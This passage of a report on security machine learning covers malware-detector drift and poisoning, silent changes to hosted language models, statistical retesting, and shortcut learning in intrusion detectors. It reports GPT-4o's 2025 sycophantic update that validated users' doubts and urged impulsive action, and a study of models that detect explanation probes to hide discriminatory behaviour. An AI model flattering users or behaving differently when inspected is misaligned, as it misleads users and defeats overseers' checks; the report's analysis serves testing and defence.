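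Rejection does not always help either. Pendlebury and colleagues tried a simpler version based on the detectors' probabilities. It raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72, but had to reject 10,283 apps over two years to do so. It lowered MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. No version can reject spyware whose features match those of an ordinary messaging app, because the detector has nothing unusual to measure.

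### What retraining costs

Retraining gives the detector examples of recent malware, but someone has to establish which recent files are malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained both detectors every month for two years, adding different shares of the new apps. When they added only some of the apps, they chose the ones the detector was least certain about.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels needed over two years | Drebin AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
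|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

One label a day gave Drebin more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling every file took about 99 labels a day, more than the average company could manage, and was barely better than labelling a tenth of them. But analysts who label only the uncertain files won't see a new malware family that gets confidently low scores, so the detector may never learn about it. Adding a small random sample would give them some chance of finding it.

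Automatic labelling can reduce analysts' work further. In Minnei, Manca and colleagues' *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), analysts label a small selection of files and the researchers retrain the detector on them. The updated detector then labels the files it is most confident about, and the researchers add these to the training set. On Windows and Android files, this reduced the number of labels needed from analysts by up to 90 per cent, and the detector was about as accurate as when every file was labelled.

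A detector that updates itself using its own verdicts can end up training on its own mistakes. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that works this way. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as wrong labels led to worse updates, which led to more wrong labels. This is less likely if analysts label some files before each update, because the detector then learns from some of the new malware before it starts labelling.

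A team also has to decide when to retrain. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only after a drift alarm. Across 400 experiments with different models and malware families, waiting for an alarm was almost as accurate as regular retraining, with less retraining. They conclude that companies could easily automate the whole process. But retraining needs labels, even though the alarms don't, so a company would still need a trustworthy source of them. Some losses of accuracy also trigger no alarm, so it would be prudent to retrain occasionally without one.

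A retrained detector can make mistakes that the old one did not. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors forgot old malware as they learned from new samples, and the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Vendors should test each update on both old and new malware before releasing it. They should also test it on common business software, because an update that catches more malware but quarantines the payroll program may do more damage than it prevents.

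Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the detector, because much of the new training data comes from them. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how planted examples that form a consistent pattern can cause a false drift alarm or make the model adapt incorrectly. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the tools that monitor for drift, so those tools need testing as well as the detector. A vendor that retrains automatically should know where each training file came from and keep a separate set of test files that outsiders cannot add to.

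### What a leader could have asked

A security leader could ask the vendor what share of malware the detector missed in each recent month, counting only malware that first appeared after the detector's training ended.

The vendor's reply should give the date of the last training file, the number of malicious files tested each month, and the share of harmless files flagged at the threshold the company uses. The number of files matters because if a detector misses ten of 100, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. The vendor should also explain who decided which files were malicious, and how long after the files appeared they did so. If the newest reliable figures are three months old, the vendor should say so and describe what it monitors in the meantime.

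Even a high score on a shuffled test does not show whether a vendor's detector will stay accurate as malware changes. A vendor's claim that it retrains every week is more encouraging, but the leader still needs to know where the labels come from and what happens when the new version does worse than the old one. If the vendor reports that its drift monitor raised no alerts all year, the leader can ask how many files people checked after the detector passed them.

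## Hosted models that change after the customer has tested them

A malware detector can lose accuracy even when its code stays the same. A hosted model's code may also change, because the provider runs and maintains the model on its own computers. Customers only send the model questions over the internet, so a change that makes its answers worse won't appear in their own change records.

### How a rented model changes

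A security assistant's answers depend on several parts that the provider can change without asking the customer. The provider or vendor usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "keep answers short", before the analyst's question. Settings control, for example, how long the model may reason before it answers. A safety filter may block the question or send it to a different model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, determine how likely each possible next word is, and software on the provider's servers picks one. The provider can also retire the model.

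Security teams have a particular reason to watch safety filters, because their questions about malware can look like an attacker's. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex describes answers that suddenly became slower and felt different. The user's logs showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. The user also mentions verifying an account on OpenAI's page for cybersecurity work, so a safety filter may have redirected the requests. One unconfirmed post is weak evidence, but any team can easily run the same check by recording the model name returned with each answer.

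### An update that made GPT-4o too agreeable

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) records users' complaints. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty version for about five days.

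The problem came from training. OpenAI trains its models by scoring many of their responses and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

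The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users' reactions were positive, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

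The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly. Likewise, an analyst who asks "this is just the backup job, isn't it?" may be pleased with a "yes" even when it leads them to close a real alert.

### Three faults in serving Claude

A model's answers can get worse even if nobody retrains it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in its Claude models in August and September 2025 entirely to faults in the systems that run them.

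| Fault | Effect | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long documents | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with rollout until 18 September |
| Software gave unlikely words a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Software sometimes dropped the most probable word | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, possibly other models | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

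Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

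The third fault had been present for months. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also happened to hide this one. In August they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. The fault then came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same question could work once and fail the next time.

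Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company admits it relied too heavily on tests with a lot of random variation. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

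The rate of misrouting also depended on how customers reached the model. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud. A company that tested Claude through Bedrock while its staff used Anthropic's own service would probably have found nothing. Official notices were not fully reliable either. Anthropic's status notice for customers, *Model output quality* (2025), declared the incident resolved on 17 September, a day before the fix on Bedrock was complete according to the postmortem.

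### More faults in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in products such as Claude Code, and customers who used the model directly through its application programming interface (API) were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, quality had fallen only slightly. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A customer who had set the effort explicitly would presumably have avoided the problem.

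On 26 March Anthropic made a change meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed several human and automated reviews, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

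OpenAI had similar trouble with Codex. In May the head of Codex acknowledged that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 there for about 48 hours, according to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. In September the product lead described several problems with GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some servers were misconfigured, which measurably lowered the quality of answers passing through them. An optional experiment, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or reply to an old message. Instructions that customers had written for earlier models also caused trouble, in some cases by preventing Astra from checking its work.

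Investigating complaints does not always uncover a fault of this kind. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an inquiry into complaints from 2025, found no single large cause, only smaller problems and shifts in behaviour. For example, the model sometimes deleted and recreated a file when it could not apply an edit. All these accounts come from the providers or their staff, and customers can do little to check them unless they keep their own measurements.

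### When a version disappears

Many providers offer pinned versions of a model, which customers request by a specific name that often contains a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Requests for plain "gpt-5" may go to a newer version when the provider releases one. Pinning prevents that change until the provider retires the pinned version.

Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists several pinned versions among the models OpenAI scheduled to shut down that day. The shutdown also covered models that customers had fine-tuned on their own examples. More retirements followed within weeks.

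| Model | Warning | Retirement date in 2026 | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 (OpenAI) | Six months | 11 December | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Two months | 30 November | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Four weeks | 1 December | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The OpenAI dates come from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and the Anthropic dates come from oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of model retirements. For Google, TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026) counts from 2 November, when Google marked the model as deprecated.

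Google's arrangement is riskier for a security team than a failed request, which somebody at least notices. A tool that the team approved with Gemini 2.5 Pro can keep answering with a model that nobody there has tested. The replacement also belongs to Google's Flash range rather than its Pro range, and it no longer accepts some of the settings that control randomness.

Even a customer with six months' warning may have little time to test the replacement. On 13 November OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 was GPT-6.1 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). By 1 December it was GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to close on 30 November, 11 days before GPT-5's retirement. A customer that kept its test questions there would have had to move them before making a final comparison.

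### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Complaints that hosted models were getting worse date back to at least 2023, when OpenAI denied them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

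Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. In the programming test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running as it stood, and the researchers had not tested whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell by less, from 84 to 51 per cent.

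*Claude Code Nerfed Postmortem*, an article on the 2026 faults, presents the paper as an academic precedent for customers' suspicions. It is a good precedent for unannounced changes in behaviour but a weaker one for declining ability. The distinction matters less to a customer whose tools depend on the model behaving consistently. If a program closes alerts when an answer begins with "benign", it will stop closing them when the model starts to write "Verdict: benign", even if the verdict is correct.

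The prime number example also shows a mistake to avoid when building a test. If every question were about a real attack, a model that calls everything an attack would get full marks.

### Testing with a fixed set of questions

A fixed test set is a set of questions with known answers that a team reruns at intervals. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score suggests that the model or something around it has changed. For the same reason, the set cannot show whether the model copes with new kinds of attack. Testing that requires fresh cases.

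A security team can build a set of test questions from closed incidents, both attacks and false alarms. Some questions should include a wrong suggestion from the analyst, to detect the kind of agreeableness that OpenAI's tests missed. The team should send the questions through the same product its analysts use, since a test through Anthropic's API would have missed all three faults of spring 2026. A few tests should imitate long sessions with breaks, because the fault of 26 March appeared only after an hour's pause.

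Suppose an assistant answers 92 per cent of questions correctly in January and 86 per cent in October. Whether that is a real fall depends on how many questions there were. If the team used a different random sample each time, it can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the share of all answers that were right, here 0.89. The bottom half of the formula estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. If nothing has changed, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in 20, so people often use 1.96 as the limit.

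With 200 questions each time, z = 0.06 ÷ 0.0313, or about 1.9, which is just short of the threshold. With 400, z = 0.06 ÷ 0.0221, or about 2.7. The smaller test would detect a true six-point fall only about half the time, and the larger one about three-quarters of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 92 to 89 per cent, the team would need about 1,500 questions in each sample. Most customers' tests would therefore miss a drop of the size that Anthropic found in April 2026.

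Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. When Anthropic's misrouting affected 0.8 per cent of requests, it would have affected about three questions in a test of 400.

### Comparing the same questions

The calculation above assumes two separate samples. A team that reruns the same 200 questions can do better by comparing each answer with the earlier answer to the same question. Here is one way the scores of 92 and 86 per cent could arise.

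| | Right in October | Wrong in October |
|---|---|---|
| Right in January | 170 | 14 |
| Wrong in January | 2 | 14 |

The 184 questions on which the result stayed the same tell the team nothing about change. If the model were no better or worse than before, the other 16 should divide roughly equally between improvements and failures. Instead, 14 got worse and two got better. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for such results, gives

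z = (14 − 2) ÷ √(14 + 2) = 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0

That is well above 1.96, although the scores and the number of questions are the same as before. With so few changed answers, an exact calculation is safer, and it gives a probability of about 1 in 240 that chance alone would produce such an uneven split. If 26 answers had got worse and 14 had got better, the overall scores would still have been 92 and 86 per cent, but z would have been only 1.9. A team should therefore keep every answer as well as the total score.

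The customer should also measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed. In *How we know a router performance result is real*, Hall describes how the software company Apollo does this for ordinary software. Apollo runs each speed test five times and compares two versions only if the repeats agree. Hall points out that a test that is too noisy gives the same reassuring result as a healthy product.

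A team can do the same with a hosted model by running its test questions five times before approval, on different days and at different hours. McNemar's test assumes that answers vary independently from one question to the next, so it doesn't account for a bad hour that affects many answers at once. Anthropic's misrouting tended to persist for a user once it had begun, so one run might have included many poor answers and the next none. If ordinary runs differ by 10 questions, a later fall of 12 is weak evidence of a change.

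Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that tests every week and uses 1.96 as its limit should expect two or three alarms a year from a model that has not changed, about half of them apparent improvements. It makes sense to rerun the questions before calling the provider. If another language model marks the answers, the team should check that model too, because stricter marking would lower the scores just as a worse assistant would.

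### Is it still the same model?

A team can also test whether an interface still serves the same model without judging which answers are right. On the day it approves the model, it saves ten answers to each of, say, 25 prompts. Later it collects ten more for each and measures how much the two batches differ. It then mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them randomly into two batches and measures the difference again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, something has probably changed.

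*Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) compares a hosted model's answers with those of a reference version, using maximum mean discrepancy, a kind of measure also used to detect changes in malware. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those produced with Meta's released weights.

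Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could run the original for comparison. A customer of a closed model can compare today's answers only with older ones from the same provider, which may have come from a faulty server. A difference the test detects may also be an improvement. When Anthropic repaired its third fault, it warned that the correct software might choose slightly different words in some cases. The test costs little to run, so a customer can use it to decide when to run the full set of questions, but it cannot replace them.

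### Pinning, notices and the right to go back

Pinning a version normally keeps the model's weights the same, but the servers running it can still change. In August 2025, for example, customers who had asked for Sonnet 4 by name got degraded answers. The system prompt and default settings of a product built on the model may also change. A customer who buys a security assistant may not know which model it uses, so the contract should require the vendor to name the version, report it with each answer, and give notice before changing the model, prompt, settings or filters.

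Advance notice helps only with planned changes. Anthropic could not have warned customers in early August about a fault it had not yet found. A vendor also cannot promise much more notice than it receives, and cloud services may follow different schedules from the model's developer. TecAdmin notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude. To be useful, a notice period needs to be long enough to run the test set on the replacement, correct what fails and run it again while the old version is still available.

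A right to return to the previous version is useful after a bad update. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version ready to run. But once a provider has retired a version, a security vendor may be unable to return to it, even if the vendor promised to in its contract. The customer should therefore also have the right to switch off the AI feature, or stop it from closing alerts, without losing the rest of the product.

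A company can avoid forced retirements by running an open model on its own servers. It then controls when the model changes, but it has to maintain the servers, and its own engineers can introduce faults like Anthropic's.

### What a leader could have asked

A security leader whose team relies on a hosted model could ask who would notice if it got worse tonight, and how soon.

A good plan for retesting a hosted model names the person responsible and sets a schedule. For example, that person might every Monday send 400 questions based on the company's own incidents through the product that analysts use. The plan records the score on the day of approval, the normal variation between runs and the smallest drop the test can reliably detect. It also states what happens after a confirmed drop, such as removing the assistant's permission to close alerts until someone finds the cause.

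Pinning the model version gives only partial protection, because server faults can still affect a pinned model. Relying on the provider to report a problem is a poor safeguard, given that Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation in 2025. Relying on the customer's own analysts is better, since users noticed first in both of that year's cases, but it works only if the analysts have somewhere to report their suspicions and someone compares those reports with test results.

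## Intrusion detectors that score well for the wrong reasons

Retesting can show that a model has changed, but not that it has relied on an accident of the test data from the start. If every attack in a test came from one laptop, a detector that flags anything from that laptop will get full marks each time the test is repeated. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model uses a clue that predicts the right answer in the available data but has little to do with the actual problem, and the flaw goes unnoticed until someone checks what produced the score.

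In *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues examined seven published models of network traffic, most of them built for security. They approximated each model with a decision tree, read the tree, and tested whether its clues made sense. They chose models with public code and data, so their results are a warning rather than an estimate of how common the problem is.

### A small tree that copies the detector

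A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. A person can read a small tree in a minute, which nobody can do with a neural network. A readable model that imitates another model is called a surrogate. Trustee, a program by Jacobs and colleagues, builds a surrogate as follows.

1. It runs the training data through the detector and records the detector's answers.
2. It trains a tree on a random sample of the data, typically 30 per cent, to predict the detector's answers rather than the correct ones.
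3. It finds cases where the tree and the detector disagree, adds them to the data and trains another tree. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that best matches the detector.
4. It cuts this tree back to the branches that handle the most cases, typically ten.
5. It repeats the whole process about ten times and keeps the tree that agrees most with the others.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree's answers match the detector's. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues use the F1 score, calculated against the detector's answers instead of the correct ones. A tree can therefore have perfect fidelity to a detector that is always wrong. All seven models had trees with a fidelity of at least 0.99, although cutting a tree back can lower its fidelity.

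High overall agreement can mislead when attacks are rare, just as accuracy can. If a detector flagged 218 of 10,000 alerts, a tree that flagged none would agree with it on 97.8 per cent of them but explain none of its flags. A tree with low overall agreement may still be informative if one branch accounts for nearly every case of one kind of attack.

### A VPN detector that recognised how files were saved

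One of the seven models was a neural network that used the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish virtual private network (VPN) traffic, which travels inside an encrypted connection, from ordinary traffic. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 per cent. But a decision tree with only three checks, each on a single byte, reproduced all the model's decisions on the test data.

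The tree split the traffic mainly by whether byte 49 was 17 or lower. Jacobs and colleagues opened the recordings to find out what that byte contained. Packets of ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, which includes the addresses of network cards, but about 90 per cent of the VPN samples had no such header. In those VPN samples, byte 49 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17, whereas in ordinary traffic it was part of a network card's address and usually higher, so the model had learned to tell the files apart by how they had been saved.

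The researchers then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. The model's score did not change. If the tree had fully described the model, every VPN session would have passed as ordinary.

| Bytes altered | Model's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The model could still use other accidental clues. After the researchers altered the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, it performed little better than chance.

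Some of that fall may occur because the altered files are unfamiliar to the model, not just because a clue is missing. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) points out that altering fields only at test time gives a model a kind of input absent from its training data. Removing the clue and retraining the model avoids this problem.

The result also shows the limits of fidelity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a surrogate that matches a model on a sample of cases from one that matches it on every possible input. Trustee's trees are the first kind, so a tree with perfect fidelity on existing data may still differ from the model on new data.

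### Removing one clue after another

Jacobs and colleagues examined and retrained nPrintML, an intrusion detector with an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular collection of recorded attacks. The detector takes 4,480 features as input, each representing one bit of a packet header.

The top of the tree used bits from the time to live (TTL), a number that limits how many routers can forward a packet. Each router lowers it by one, and its starting value depends on the operating system. Most of the attacks came from a Kali Linux computer with a starting TTL of 64, while the attacks that flooded a target with traffic came from a Windows computer with a starting TTL of 128. The dataset's creators had also launched the attacks from outside the network and recorded harmless traffic from inside it, so a packet's TTL indicated where it came from.

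The researchers removed the TTL, retrained the model, and repeated the process with the next most prominent clue until only the options field of one header remained. The F1 score was still 0.990. A vendor could therefore remove a clue that a customer had complained about, report almost the same score, and still be selling a detector that relied on accidental clues.

On about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, the original model's average F1 was 0.282. It recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows and only 14 per cent of 1,366 port scans, in which an attacker probes a network for openings. The labels came from another detector, Suricata, and are probably imperfect, but a few wrong labels could not explain why the model missed every denial-of-service flow. The port scans in the training data had mostly consisted of one packet, so the model had learned to identify scans by the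 absence of a second packet, but most of the campus scans had one.

A model trained on the same dataset seemed to recognise Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal part of its memory. The model was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and it scored 1.00 on a test that contained just three Heartbleed samples. Trustee's tree identified the attack by the server's largest packet, which is related to leaking memory. But the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection between requests, which produced unusually long waiting times. Jacobs and colleagues used the same tool to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each leak, and the forest detected none of them.

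The tree would have predicted the opposite, because the new attacks still produced large packets. Here and in the VPN case, the surrogate helped the researchers find a flaw in the data but poorly predicted what the model would do next.

Better data can remove one shortcut but may reveal another. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee's trees to decide how to collect new training data. After the researchers dealt with a TTL shortcut, all their models relied on a field describing how much data a computer was initially ready to receive. They changed the data collection again but could not guarantee that no other shortcuts remained.

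### How common are these faults?

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020, published at USENIX Security in 2022) looked for ten common faults in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. Accidental clues were clearly present in 20 per cent of the papers. In some others, the researchers could not tell whether there were any, because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions. The team chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

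They also showed how such a clue can affect a malware detector. In a large collection of Android apps, most harmless apps came from Google Play, while much of the malware came from Chinese app stores. The detector, Drebin, caught 96.4 per cent of the malware in this mixture, but 84.6 per cent when all the apps came from Google Play. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent. Drebin's five strongest signs of a harmless app included the address play.google.com.

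Later reviews suggest that the habit has continued despite the warning. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine faults in each. The papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the faults present. The earlier review used a different list of faults, so comparing the two doesn't show whether research has improved.

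*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) studies software that identifies apps from their encrypted traffic. On one dataset, a model had an F1 of 0.992 when traffic from the same recording could appear in both training and test data, but 0.567 when it could not. In the easier test, the server's address alone was enough for an F1 of 0.999. On another dataset, separating the recordings made no difference, but testing on servers absent from the training data lowered F1 from 0.78 to 0.59. A vendor's assurance that it separated training and test data is therefore incomplete unless the vendor specifies how, for example by recording or by server.

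Sharma and colleagues recommend a check that takes seconds. Before training the full model, developers try to predict the answers from one identifying field at a time, such as the server's address. If one field does almost as well as the full model, the test is probably too easy. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes a similar check and reports that models with a single rule do well on most security datasets.

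Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, also look for suspicious fields in the data, because Trustee's findings depend on the classifier and the explanation method. They measured how strongly each field in 19 datasets was associated with the correct answers. A strong association only makes a field suspect, since a real sign of attack would have one too, so someone who understands the network still has to decide whether the field is misleading or a real sign of attack.

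Guessing which clue a model uses can be misleading. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied a dataset in which one computer produced 99.5 per cent of the attack traffic in six of seven categories. Yet removing all the host addresses lowered the score of LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees, only from 88.4 to 88.1 per cent. Timestamps mattered more. Each type of attack had taken place in its own period, and adding timestamps to the features that described traffic behaviour raised LightGBM's score from 92.6 to 99.3 per cent. The size of this gain is uncertain because the lower score varied by about eight points across only three runs.

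### Dividing a score between two clues

A surrogate tree describes a model's general behaviour. An analyst investigating a single alert wants to know what produced its score. Feature attribution shows this by dividing the score among the inputs.

Suppose a detector gives each login a risk score based on whether the login came from a new country (feature A) and whether the user downloaded a lot of data (feature B).

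| Features present | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 40% |
| B only | 20% |
| Both | 90% |

A login with both features scores 80 points more than one with neither. How much of that is due to the new country? If A comes first, it adds 30 points (from 10 to 40). If B is already present, A adds 70 (from 20 to 90). The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

A's contribution = (30 + 70) ÷ 2 = 50 points

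B's contribution = (10 + 50) ÷ 2 = 30 points

The contributions add up to the full 80 points. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method to divide the gains of cooperation among the people who produced them. With more features, the calculation averages what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. That soon becomes impractical, since the 78 features in CIC-IDS-2017 have about 3 × 10²³ combinations. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, therefore often relies on estimates. LIME, another popular method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores.

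The 50 points describe the model's calculation. They do not show that the score is correct, that the new country caused the risk, or that routing the same login through the office would make it safe. An attribution for nPrintML might correctly assign most of the score to the TTL, but the verdict would still depend on which computer the researchers had used. The analyst has to judge that a new country is a reasonable cause for concern and a TTL of 64 is not.

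### Explanations that disagree or deceive

Different methods can give different answers because there are several reasonable ways to define a feature's importance. One is how much the feature adds to the score when it is the only one present, and another is how much the score falls when it is removed. The table applies both measures and the Shapley value to the login and to a detector with two interchangeable clues. That detector gives a score of 90 per cent if either clue or both are present, and 10 per cent otherwise.

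| Measure | Login: A | Login: B | Interchangeable clues: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added when alone | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Points lost when removed | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 30 | 40 |

For the interchangeable clues, one measure assigns each clue full credit and another assigns it none, and both calculations are correct. The zero resembles the result when Jacobs and colleagues altered three bytes in the VPN samples and the model performed as before. If a buyer sees no change after a clue is removed, that does not show that the model never used it.

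The same method can also produce different trees from the same model. When Jacobs and colleagues extracted 50 trees from the Heartbleed model using different random samples, most agreed closely, but the average agreement fell to about 80 per cent for a few. Trustee therefore compares several trees before choosing one. A vendor that shows a single chart should be able to say how much the chart changes when someone runs the method again.

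Another difficulty with SHAP and LIME is that they must estimate what the model would do without a given feature. Most models can't run with a missing input, so these methods fill the gap with values from other cases. This may produce a combination that never occurs in practice, such as a one-packet connection that transferred a gigabyte, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real connections.

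A dishonest developer can exploit this. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model could distinguish real cases from the artificial ones used by LIME and SHAP. It made discriminatory decisions about real people but harmless ones on the artificial cases, so the explanations could point to an innocent feature. The study does not suggest that security vendors do the same, but a supplier's reassuring explanation is weak evidence unless somebody also tests the product on real cases.

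Arp and colleagues acknowledge these methods' limitations but still recommend them for finding accidental clues. An explanation that gives most of the weight to play.google.com is a good reason to investigate, but one that lists only sensible clues is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Should the model be readable from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when much depends on a decision, people should use models they can read rather than opaque models explained after the fact. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace the model, and any other explanation will be wrong about some decisions, possibly the important ones. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate.

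Some results from security support her. Arp and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in program code, and that a simple statistical method detected an attack by the Mirai malware almost as well as Kitsune, a far more complex system. Accidental clues in the data may have made both tasks too easy, but in that case the tests still gave no good evidence that the extra complexity was worthwhile.

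Explainable models do lose accuracy on some tasks. *Mapping the Internet* (2021) notes that a random forest is usually much more accurate than a single tree, and much harder to explain. Roy and Minu compared a linear model, which adds up weighted features, with LightGBM, using only features that described the traffic's behaviour. The models' overall scores were close, at 90.6 and 92.6 per cent, but there were large differences in the share of attacks they caught.

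| Attack | Linear model | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| Injected messages to smart devices | 45.9% | 88.6% |
| Brute-force attack | 28.8% | 92.8% |
| Hidden signals in domain-name lookups | 0% | 0% |

The brute-force figures come from only 223 attack flows and varied widely between runs. Even so, a company worried about such attacks would have a good reason to prefer the opaque model. The timestamp results favor the linear model. Timestamps inflated LightGBM's score by nearly seven points but left the linear model's unchanged, because a weighted sum could not single out scattered periods of attack.

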